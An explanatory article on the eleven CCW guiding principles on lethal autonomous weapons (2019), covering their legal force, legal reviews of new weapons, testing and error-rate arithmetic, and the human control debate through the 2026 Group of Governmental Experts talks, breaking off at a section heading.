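# The Eleven Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons (2019): How Humanitarian Law Is Applied to Them

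## What the eleven principles say and what force they have

The eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons are a text of about a page that the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in Geneva in November 2019. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further intervention by its operator. An example is a drone that a soldier sends over ten kilometres of front to look for tanks, and that dives on whatever its software classifies as a tank. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The United States, Russia and China accepted the principles, and so did governments that were pressing for a binding treaty. The need for all of them to agree explains much of the wording.

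### The convention and the Group

The CCW is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, which it calls "High Contracting Parties". Its articles are mostly general, and the restrictions are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. States began informal talks on autonomous weapons under the convention in 2014, and in December 2016 a review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (the Group), as the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2017) records.

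Despite its name, the Group is a meeting of government delegations. It is open to every CCW party, and other states, international organisations and campaigners also attend. Its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that states deliberately left the mandate loose because they still disagreed about what the problem was after three years of talks.

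Both the Group and the full meeting of parties decide by consensus, which means a text passes only if no state objects. Every party can in effect veto a text, even over a single verb. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" at the review conference of November 2026, and the other states settled for "elaborate". Where a phrase in the 2019 principles is oddly vague, the most likely reason is that a state objected to a clearer one.

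### Three rules on attacks

Most of the principles refer in some way to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how armed conflict is fought. Three of its rules matter most here, and Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States spelled out how they apply to autonomous weapons in *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022).

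Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only against military objectives. A gun crew may shell an ammunition truck but not the civilian bus behind it.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" they expect to gain. Suppose an enemy mortar is firing from the roof of an occupied apartment block. The mortar is a lawful target, but a commander who destroys the block to stop it, expecting to kill forty residents, almost certainly breaks the rule.

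Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker takes beforehand to spare civilians. The six states define "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances of the time. For example, an officer ordered to destroy a railway bridge checks the timetable and strikes between passenger trains.

All three rules depend on a person's judgement, made in good faith on the information available at the time. With an autonomous weapon, that person may make the judgement well before the weapon picks out its target, and most of the argument about these weapons starts from that gap in time.

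### From ten "possible" principles to eleven

The Group met twice in 2018, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) set out ten "possible guiding principles" on which delegations already agreed. The delegations did not agree on what to do next, and the report lists their proposals: a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration, practical work on applying existing law, or no further legal measures. According to E-International Relations, France and Germany had proposed the declaration as a compromise that would not be legally binding.

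In 2019 Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia became chair. The Group had seven official meeting days, and he added three informal ones. The Group dropped the word "possible" from the list and inserted a new principle (c), on human-machine interaction. This moved every later principle down one letter, so the principle on legal reviews, which is (d) in 2018 documents, is now (e).

*While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) reports that the last session ran until 03:08 on 22 August. Much of the dispute that year was over vocabulary. Most states wanted to use the term "human control". Australia and the United States disliked it, and the United States preferred "human judgement". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the Group's 2019 report. Principle (c) uses "human-machine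 interaction", one of several compromise terms in circulation.

The parties met from 13 to 15 November 2019. In their *Rapport final* (2019), they endorsed the principles, attached them as Annex III, and told the Group it could develop them further. They endorsed them "after considerable debate", according to the Arms Control Association, and could not agree to start formal work on a legal instrument.

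By then, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and dozens of other countries had already endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, on 26 September 2019, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) reported. They acted as the Alliance for Multilateralism, an initiative led by France and Germany. The declaration has four short paragraphs, with the eleven principles attached, and encourages states "to promote the worldwide application" of the principles. The French Foreign Ministry's page *Alliance for Multilateralism* includes the "11 Principles" among the Alliance's initiatives.

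The British non-profit Article 36 remarked in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that the new label let France and Germany claim to have delivered the political declaration they had promised, while the content stayed the same. That seems right, since the declaration has fewer states behind it than the CCW endorsement and adds no commitment about any particular weapon. Its wording of principle (c) also differs slightly from the CCW text, so the CCW annex is the one to cite.

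### The principles, sorted by what they do

Two of the eleven principles restate existing law. Under (a), IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including autonomous ones. The organisation Article 36 objects that this adds nothing, since no state had argued otherwise, and that it omits human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside the conduct of hostilities, for instance by police. Both objections are fair, but (a) is still modestly useful because a government that has affirmed it will find it awkward to argue later that some software is too new for existing law to cover.

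Principle (e) concerns the legal review of new weapons but does not prescribe a method for it. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, "determination must be made" whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The wording follows Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions almost phrase for phrase.

Three principles deal with human responsibility. Under principle (b), the central one, people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this responsibility across the weapon's whole life cycle. Principle (d) adds that states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using emerging weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

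Principle (c) is the longest and the most important for practice. Human-machine interaction can take various forms at various stages, and it "should ensure" that the use of the weapon complies with international law. States should consider the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole when deciding how much interaction it needs and of what kind. An anti-missile gun on a warship in open sea and an armed drone over a town may therefore need quite different arrangements. The text sets no minimum and does not require anyone to watch the weapon while it operates or be able to stop it. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the addition in *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), while asking states to work out what human control consists of. The organisation Article 36 judged (c) useful, "but only as a placeholder".

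Under principle (f), a state that develops or acquires such a weapon should consider physical security, protection against hacking and "data spoofing" (feeding the weapon false information), and the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups getting hold of it. Under (g), risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks should be part of design, development, testing and deployment. Both principles could apply to nearly any modern weapon, and (g) covers emerging technologies in "any weapons systems". The organisation Article 36, which finds little to like elsewhere, sees some promise in (g) because of this breadth. The loose wording leaves room for assessing harms that the law on individual attacks does not capture, such as the cumulative effect of using a weapon many times.

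The remaining four tell a state little about how to build or use a weapon. They set terms for the debate.

- Principle (h) asks for consideration of how the technology might help in "upholding compliance with IHL". The United States was the main force behind this idea; its argument, which Russia shared in 2019, was that such weapons could apply force more precisely. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan feared the opposite effect.
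- Principle (i) warns policymakers not to anthropomorphise the technology. People on all sides slip into this. To object that a weapon "cannot apply the rule of proportionality" is to treat the rule as the weapon's duty, when it is the commander's.
- Principle (j) protects "peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies" from being hampered by the talks or by any policy that comes out of them. Nobody defined the phrase.
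- Principle (k) calls the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the issue. The article is indefinite, so states that affirmed it remain free to take the matter elsewhere.

### What binds a state and what does not

The principles are neither a treaty nor a protocol to the CCW, and they have no signature clause or date of entry into force. Even a protocol would bind only the states that consented to it. The opening lines reflect this status. According to them, international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should "guide the continued work of the Group", and the eleven points were "affirmed, without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

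Each of those expressions limits what a state committed to. Affirming a statement means agreeing that it is sound. Drafters who want to create a duty write "shall" or "undertake". The reference to the Group's work means that the principles are addressed to the negotiators first, before any defence ministry. "Without prejudice" keeps every position open, so a state that accepted (c) in 2019 may later argue for a strict legal requirement of human control, or for none.

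Part of the list still binds states because it repeats obligations that already exist in treaties or in customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Custom binds every state to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and to the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering. Under the rules on state responsibility, a state answers for the acts of its armed forces, and the six states confirmed in 2022 that this includes acts involving autonomous weapons.

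A principle's verb is a fair guide to whether it restates existing law or adds something new. "Must" occurs only in (b), (d) and (e), where it rests on law that states had already accepted. Nearly everything new uses "should".

| Principle | Key wording | Does existing law bind the state anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies | "continues to apply fully" | Yes, in armed conflict |
| (b) Human responsibility | "must be retained" | Largely, since the law's duties fall on states and people; the "life cycle" sentence goes beyond it |
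| (c) Human-machine interaction | "should ensure" | Lawful use, yes; a particular form of interaction, no |
| (d) Accountability | "must be ensured" | As far as "applicable international law" already reaches |
| (e) Legal review | "must be made" | Yes for parties to Additional Protocol I; open to dispute for others |
| (f) Security and proliferation | "should be considered" | No general duty under IHL |
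| (g) Risk assessment | "should be part of" | No general duty, though precautions and legal reviews call for some of the same work |
| (h) to (k) Framing | "should", "offers" | No |

Principle (e) opens with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law". The organisation Article 36 reads this phrase as tying the duty to its treaty source. On that reading, nobody can cite the principle as proof that the full duty is customary law. This matters for states such as the United States, which has not ratified Additional Protocol I.

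A hypothetical case shows how the two layers work together. A state fields an armed drone without protecting its navigation against false signals. An opponent feeds it such signals, and the drone strikes a market. The state has disregarded principle (f), but that alone does not breach the law, and other governments can only reproach it. Whether the state broke the law depends on the rule on precautions. It may well have done so if the people who planned the attack knew or should have known of the weakness and could feasibly have done something about it. This would be true even if the Group had never written the principles.

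Political commitments do carry some weight. In remarks reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the principles an existing "entry point" for governing AI. The six states based their 2022 proposal on the principles and repeated all eleven word for word. They also repeated the "without prejudice" clause and offered to implement their own additions only "as appropriate".

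### What is missing from the text

The principles do not define the weapons. In 2018 some delegations thought a working definition was essential, while others thought the talks could proceed without one. Delegations still disagreed in 2019. India suggested that the capacity to learn or to redefine a mission should be a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru found that too narrow. In the late-night session of August 2019, Russia insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic. The Group agreed on language much later. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The report that the Group adopted in September 2026 also characterises the weapons, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses.

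The lack of an agreed definition matters less than one might expect because several principles do not depend on the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Principle (a) covers "all weapons systems", (b) weapons systems generally, (e) any "new weapon", and (g) emerging technologies in any weapon. A state cannot avoid these principles by arguing that its drone is merely "automated", but it can try that argument with (c) and (f), which apply to weapons "based on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", a phrase with no agreed scope.

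The text also adds no prohibitions. Principle (e) only refers to ones that exist elsewhere. At the November 2019 meeting, the ICRC asked states whether weapons designed to use force against persons were acceptable at all, and whether to limit how long and over how large an area an autonomous weapon may operate. The principles contain no answer to either question.

The principles also provide no means of verification, such as inspections, a reporting duty or a body that hears complaints. Some delegations had proposed an annual review mechanism for weapons reviews within the CCW, according to the *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), but the principles do not include one. CCW parties do submit national reports on compliance with the convention and its protocols, but the principles are part of neither. When the six states wrote their own implementation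 clause in 2022, they provided for sharing national policies "on a voluntary basis", subject to national security and commercial secrecy. An outsider who wants to know whether a government has honoured (e) or (g) therefore has to rely on what that government chooses to publish.

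## Reviewing an autonomous weapon before it is adopted

Principle (e) is the easiest for a defence ministry to turn into a procedure. It comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that applies to that state.

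Because the duty covers acquisition as well as development, a state that buys a finished drone has to review it for itself, even if the seller's lawyers have already approved it. The buyer may have joined different treaties, or may plan to fly the drone over towns when the seller planned to use it along a desert border. The phrase "some or all circumstances" also means that a review seldom ends in a yes or no. Most weapons are lawful in some circumstances, so the reviewer has to work out when the expected use would break the law. Neither the principle nor Article 36 prescribes a method, and states need not publish the results.

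### Who has to review, and who does

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Türkiye are not. Ukraine pointed out on 2 September 2026, in a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that membership is a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. Some non-parties have effective review procedures, while some parties have none. Nobody keeps a register of states with a standing procedure, but estimates tend to be around twenty, a small fraction of the states with a duty to conduct reviews.

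The United States is the best-documented non-party that reviews its weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Besides the ordinary legal review, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version set up a working group to support those officials. Scharre (2023), who helped write the original directive, commented that this puts "the bureaucratic machinery in place".

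Paragraph 37 of the elements that the Group adopted on 4 September 2026 deals with legal reviews. Türkiye had asked the Group to delete the phrase about the study, development, acquisition or adoption of weapons, because it came from a treaty that Türkiye had not joined. The same phrase is in principle (e), which Türkiye accepted with everyone else in 2019. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated hours before the adoption that each state would conduct these reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", and that Türkiye did not recognise the paragraph as customary law.

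### Fixing what is under review

It may be less obvious what a reviewer has to examine in an autonomous weapon than in a rifle. The drone that carries the warhead may depend on another drone's camera, a classifier on a server and a database of vehicle silhouettes, and a fault in any of them can send the warhead to the wrong place.

Paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements describes the weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts also required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues on EJIL: Talk! that dropping this requirement broadens the description. The old wording excluded a military weather station that supplies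 data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording does not exclude components on this ground, and in a network where any of several sensors might supply the data for a strike, each is arguably "capable" of contributing. Sari concludes that assets which are not weapons themselves could become subject to review under Article 36, and doubts that states intended this.

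Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari's reading fits the words better, but the difference probably matters less in practice than it appears to, because Article 36 has its own scope ("a new weapon, means or method of warfare") and applies whether or not a system meets paragraph 25. A workable rule is for the reviewer to include every component whose failure or alteration could change what the weapon hits, and to record the version of each. This rule excludes the weather station unless the targeting software uses its data to decide what counts as a tank.

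Before the adoption, the chair also put two readings of paragraph 25 on record. The first is that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of paragraph 25 by calling it a surveillance drone with a secondary strike function. The second is that the characterisation includes weapons that choose among a class of targets, such as "tanks". The chair distinguished that from a specific group that the attackers have picked out themselves, for example one particular formation.

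### Outright bans

Next, the reviewer checks whether any rule forbids the weapon in all circumstances. A munition that the law already forbids is still forbidden when the weapon that uses it is autonomous. For example, a drone that picks its own targets and sprays them with nerve agent is a chemical weapon. Two general rules also apply. A weapon must not by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and it must not be inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or keep its effects within the limits the law sets.

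The Group's rolling text of December 2025 adapted the second rule to autonomy. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use". The last phrase makes the test depend partly on where and when the weapon is used, so a weapon that passes in one setting may fail in another.

Few autonomous weapons are likely to fail outright at this stage. A tank-hunting drone, for example, has an obvious lawful use in a desert with no civilians for fifty kilometres. The lawyers still need engineers to help them find out how it behaves elsewhere.

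### From legal rules to test requirements

IHL treaties do not contain the words "predictable" or "reliable". Israel and the United States objected to such terms in the 2026 drafts partly for this reason. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, answered that the rules presuppose both qualities. A commander cannot weigh expected civilian harm, or take precautions against it, without foreseeing what the attack will do.

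Nottingham University offered definitions of four terms on 3 September, recorded in a second United Nations transcript. The table lists them alongside the legal tasks they serve and evidence that a reviewer could reasonably demand.

| Term | Nottingham University's definition, in short | Legal task | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | People can anticipate the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | Judging proportionality, taking precautions | Tests across seasons, terrain, traffic and decoys, with a list of conditions in which performance drops |
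| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the expected effects | Distinction | Error rates for each type of object, with their margins of uncertainty |
| Traceability | Records allow people to reconstruct inputs, outputs and behaviour | Investigating suspected violations | Logs that survive the destruction of the weapon |
| Explainability | People can understand inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance | Informed decisions by those who approve and use the weapon | Documentation and displays that ordinary operators can follow in trials |

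A weapon can easily be reliable in testing but unpredictable in use. A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 on a summer test range is reliable there, but it is unpredictable in January if nobody knows how it will classify a snow-covered tractor.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July 2026 draft had all four terms. By 3 September the chair had dropped "explainable", which Chile, Pakistan, Peru and others regretted. The United States still preferred to delete the whole subparagraph. Israel supported the deletion and had particular doubts about "traceable". Türkiye wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before "predictable", since no one can guarantee that a learning system will be absolutely predictable. Pakistan wanted to keep "predictable" but agreed that absolute predictability was not the aim.

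The following week, the chair presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). He described measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but he mentioned none of the four terms. The final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is therefore the source to cite for predictability, reliability or traceability as agreed language, not a draft.

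The wording on testing also changed. The July draft called for environments that were both realistic and variable, while the December 2025 draft called for "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. Utrecht University objected that without "variable", a state could satisfy the text by testing in a narrow range of settings unlike those of actual use. It suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. The United Kingdom doubted that every weapon needs simulations if other evidence can establish its performance. That is reasonable for a simple weapon, but it is hard to think of other evidence that would cover enough situations for a weapon that recognises objects by learned patterns.

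### An invented example: the 99% tank detector

Suppose a manufacturer offers a drone whose software flags 99% of the tanks in view and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian vehicles (the figures are invented). The share of flagged vehicles that are civilian depends on these two rates and on the ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks in view.

On a stretch of front with 100 tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, a drone's software flags 99 tanks and one civilian vehicle, so one flag in 100 is wrong. In a district with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the same drone flags about 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles. About half of the flagged vehicles are then civilian, even though the drone is unchanged and the manufacturer's accuracy figures still hold.

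In general, if there are *T* tanks and *C* civilian vehicles, and the software has a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the civilian share of the flagged vehicles is *fC* / (*fC* + *dT*). For the district, reducing that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one civilian vehicle in 1,900. IHL sets no percentage, so meeting the 5% figure would not make an attack lawful. The reviewer can use it only to work out how much better the software would have to be.

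Proving such a rate takes a lot of testing. Suppose the manufacturer shows the software 300 civilian vehicles and it flags none. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. To show a rate below 0.05% with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need roughly 6,000 trials without a single error. Even this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the place of use, so 6,000 pictures of the same forty cars would prove very little.

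A reviewer who receives a single accuracy figure should ask how the testers counted errors, which objects they tested the weapon on, and what mix of traffic the state expects the weapon to encounter in use.

### Enemies, thieves and cumulative harm

Test ranges also lack an enemy trying to raise the error rate. Principle (f) covers this risk when it refers to hacking and data spoofing. In the tank example, an opponent might paint patterns on civilian lorries so that the software mistakes them for tanks, or feed the drone false positions so that it searches the wrong valley. A review that fully applies (f) would include trials in which a team playing the enemy attempts both.

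Under the same principle, states should consider what happens if someone else obtains the weapon. The reviewer can ask whether someone who captures the drone could reload its target list, and whether an export customer could remove its geographical limits. On 3 September, Armenia said it regretted that the revised draft did not address transfer and diversion, according to a third United Nations transcript. Principle (f) is still the obvious text to cite on these risks.

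Principle (g), on risk assessment, is broader. Russia proposed bringing back a passage from the Group's 2019 report that makes (g) more specific. The passage covers the risk of civilian casualties throughout design, development, testing and deployment, as well as unintended engagements, loss of control of the system, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists.

Principle (g) leaves room to consider cumulative harm. Suppose, to take another invented figure, that one flight in 500 ends with a strike on a civilian vehicle. A unit that flies fifty missions will probably see none, but a force that launches 10,000 drones should expect about twenty. Article 36 does not clearly oblige anyone to estimate this total, although (g) gives a reason to do so.

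### Conditions of use

The most useful result of a review is often a list of restrictions. For the invented drone, the reviewer might approve use in a sector that civilians have left, and refuse it for any area with more than a few civilian vehicles per tank. The December 2025 draft listed limits that a state can set on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. Under the US directive, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes it, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator.

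The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. It argues that other objects can change status after the weapon is programmed and before it strikes. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back on its ordinary route by noon. States have not accepted this restriction as a general rule, but any reviewer can impose it on a particular weapon.

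Reviewers also need realistic cases to test the restrictions. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, catalogues such cases. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops that UNIDIR ran with these scenarios during the Group's last session. The workshops covered wars between states and conflicts with armed groups, where civilians and fighters are often harder to tell apart.

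The conditions work only if the officer who launches the weapon receives them in a form usable under pressure, so it is not enough to record them in a legal memorandum that stays in the capital.

### Reviewing again after changes

A software update can change a weapon in ways its earlier review did not cover. The new version may make half as many errors on average but perform worse in snow. A weapon that keeps learning after delivery is even harder to review. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that in March 2019 delegations named self-learning as a problem for reviewers.

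In the 2026 debates, states disagreed about which changes should trigger a new review. The December 2025 draft set the threshold at a "significant impact" on targeting functions or anticipated effects, and a later version changed "significant" to "substantial". The United Kingdom proposed "material" because weapons reviewers already use that term, and the chair adopted it. The United States said on 3 September that it could not accept the subparagraph. The United Kingdom raised a more technical objection, that the text had states review the modification for compliance when they should review how it affects the whole system's ability to comply. The United Kingdom's wording is right, because a modification such as a new image filter cannot be judged in isolation.

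The United States already does domestically much of what the subparagraph was meant to achieve. If the system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, the weapon goes through testing and evaluation again. Other states can do the same without waiting for agreed wording, by freezing the software at delivery, giving every update a version number, rerunning all earlier tests on it, and having lawyers review the weapon when results in any condition get worse or when it gains a new type of target. The December 2025 draft also included a safeguard for the period between updates, under which the system should not be able to alter its mission parameters significantly, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

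### How much a review can be trusted

The main objection is that states review their own weapons and keep the results to themselves. The ministry that conducts the review is usually also the customer, and it may have spent years and a great deal of money on the weapon before the lawyers see it. In 2019, delegations proposed a compendium of good practice and a checklist, and Argentina submitted a questionnaire on review mechanisms, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. By December 2025, the draft text provided only for a voluntary exchange of practice, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets.

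Some of the secrecy is justified, because test results that show when a classifier fails are valuable to an enemy. But a state could publish its procedure, the composition of its review body and the events that trigger a new review without revealing any weakness. In September 2026 the United Kingdom argued that the particular value of the review paragraph lies in exchanging practice, because this builds confidence in the standards that other states apply. Australia has convened expert meetings for this purpose since 2023. These exchanges help the states that attend but do little about the many that have no review procedure.

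States have also not agreed on what happens if a weapon fails its review. The December 2025 draft would have had states refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. On 3 September the chair removed the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall" and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

The organisation Article 36 holds that principle (e) adds nothing of value to a duty already in the Protocol. It sees more value in (g), which "arguably" reinforces the duty of review without tying it to the Protocol, and so also covers states that are not party to it. This slightly understates the value of (e), because when states negotiated the review paragraph in 2026, Switzerland and the United Kingdom both cited (e) as language that everyone had already accepted, and Switzerland used it to resist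 anything weaker.

States that prefer better reviews to new law reply that the existing rules already cover these weapons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. If automated targeting can be as precise as the United States argued in the talks on principle (h), a good review is how states can find out which weapons are that precise. Ukraine saw reviews as an emerging international standard that the Group's text could strengthen.

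These replies are persuasive about the method. Reviewers can assess learning software if they have the data, the time and the authority to reject a weapon. But they assess it only against the law that binds the state at the time. The ICRC wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Unless a state has accepted one, its reviewers can at most find that such a weapon breaks existing rules in the circumstances they examined.

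## Keeping people responsible when the weapon is used

Once a state adopts an autonomous weapon, its officers must decide when to launch it, and where and for how long it may operate. Principles (b), (c), (d) and (i) apply to those decisions and are easiest to use as a single argument.

### One argument in four principles

IHL places its duties on people, and on the states and armed groups for which they act. A drone cannot hold these duties because nobody can put it on trial or make it pay compensation. Principle (b) therefore rules out transferring accountability to machines, and principle (i) discourages language that does so by accident.

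If the machine cannot hold the duty, a person must be able to fulfil it. Principle (d) requires a human chain of command around the weapon, and under principle (c) people should interact with the weapon in whatever way keeps its use lawful. Someone in the chain must also be close enough to the attack to weigh the expected civilian harm. A general who signs a deployment order in March is responsible for it, but does not know what traffic will be on a particular road on a morning in June.

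The principles leave this last step implicit, so a state can affirm all four without specifying where its people are involved. A simple check is to list who fulfils each legal duty, when, and with what information. If the list names the system as fulfilling a duty, the arrangement conflicts with principle (b).

### How states have described the human role

The United States and Australia each submitted a working paper on this in March 2019, listed as WP.5 and WP.2 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The United States argued that IHL does not require a weapon to make legal determinations, because the people who use it make them. It distinguished between software that helps to hit a target someone has already chosen and a weapon that selects targets itself. When the weapon selects the targets, the commander has to make the legal judgement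 in advance.

Australia described a layered "system of control" that starts with law and design, continues through testing, training and rules of engagement, and ends with an evaluation of the operation. Richard Moyes, who wrote the commentary on the principles for the organisation Article 36, criticised Australia's paper and a similar British one for listing bureaucratic mechanisms and asserting that all of them worked, without answering the central questions. The criticism is fair to the extent that a captain cannot work out from the layers, however many there are, how long a drone may fly. But the Australian approach is useful after a bad strike, because it shows where else in the institution to look for the mistake.

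In 2020 the Group's chair, the Latvian ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš, invited states to submit national commentaries on putting the principles into practice. In his summary, he reported broad agreement that the human element, which principle (c) addresses, was central, and that the Group still had to work out what type and degree of human involvement was necessary.

By March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United States argues that no single threshold suits every weapon. This is a good argument against a uniform rule, but a state should still specify the level it considers appropriate for a particular weapon.

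The compromise is in paragraph 36 of the 2026 elements. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement made three days before the adoption, lists what the draft paragraph contained:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal compliance and ethical considerations;
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements;
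- assurance that only a person can change the target and mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Human Rights Watch also asked for "human" to apply to both "judgement" and "control". The wording changed during the session to "control and human judgement", which on its face leaves open who or what exercises the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

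In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them. Russia said human control was important but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods.

Hours before the adoption, Türkiye gave a narrow interpretation in a statement transcribed by the United Nations. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control at every phase. It also interpreted subparagraph (d) as allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself autonomously, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Türkiye is right about constant control, since not even the fuller December 2025 draft required it.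 It is harder to say whether the paragraph adds to existing law. No IHL rule mentions a cap on engagements, but a commander who cannot foresee an attack's effects without such a cap already needs one to comply.

### What a commander has to be able to do

A commander needs to know what the weapon will attack, how often it makes mistakes in conditions like the present ones, and what it does when it loses its radio link, but not how a neural network works. Testing before adoption should have produced this information. The US directive helps to get it to the user by requiring an interface that operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out, so a human must make any judgement it reserves for the operator.

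The 2026 talks slightly weakened the wording on understanding. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained on 3 September that understanding is hard to ensure, so the revised text called instead for the weapon's use and effects to be understandable. On a reading generous to the state, a good manual would meet that standard even if nobody read it. A ministry that takes principle (c) seriously should test whether its officers can predict what the weapon will do in a few realistic situations before letting them launch it.

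The commander then uses this knowledge to set limits. A tank-hunting drone, for example, might be allowed to attack only tanks, within an area that ends two kilometres from the nearest village, for forty minutes, and to strike only once. A stricter limit of one kind can partly make up for a looser limit of another. A long flight may be acceptable over an empty training ground, while even a few minutes can be too long over a road in use.

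Supervision is valuable if the radio link works and the person watching has enough time and information to judge what they see. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered in 2019, lists both as possible elements of meaningful human control. On a front where both sides jam radio signals, an operator may lose contact with a drone long before it finds a target. The limits set before launch are then the only control left, so a commander who expects jamming should set them as if no one will be able to supervise the drone.

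The commander also needs a way to stop the weapon. The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft asked states to ensure that people can deactivate it "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism. Because of the "and/or", a drone that no one can recall would satisfy the draft if a timer disables it. That may be acceptable for a ten-minute flight over a minefield, but much less so for a drone that circles for hours, because the timer cannot react if a convoy of refugees arrives.

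A stop button alone does not amount to control either. According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, most participants in the debate agree that control should mean more than a chance to abort at the last moment. If a drone dives for four seconds and the video arrives two seconds late, the operator has two seconds to recognise a mistake and react.

### An invented example: how long may the drones stay?

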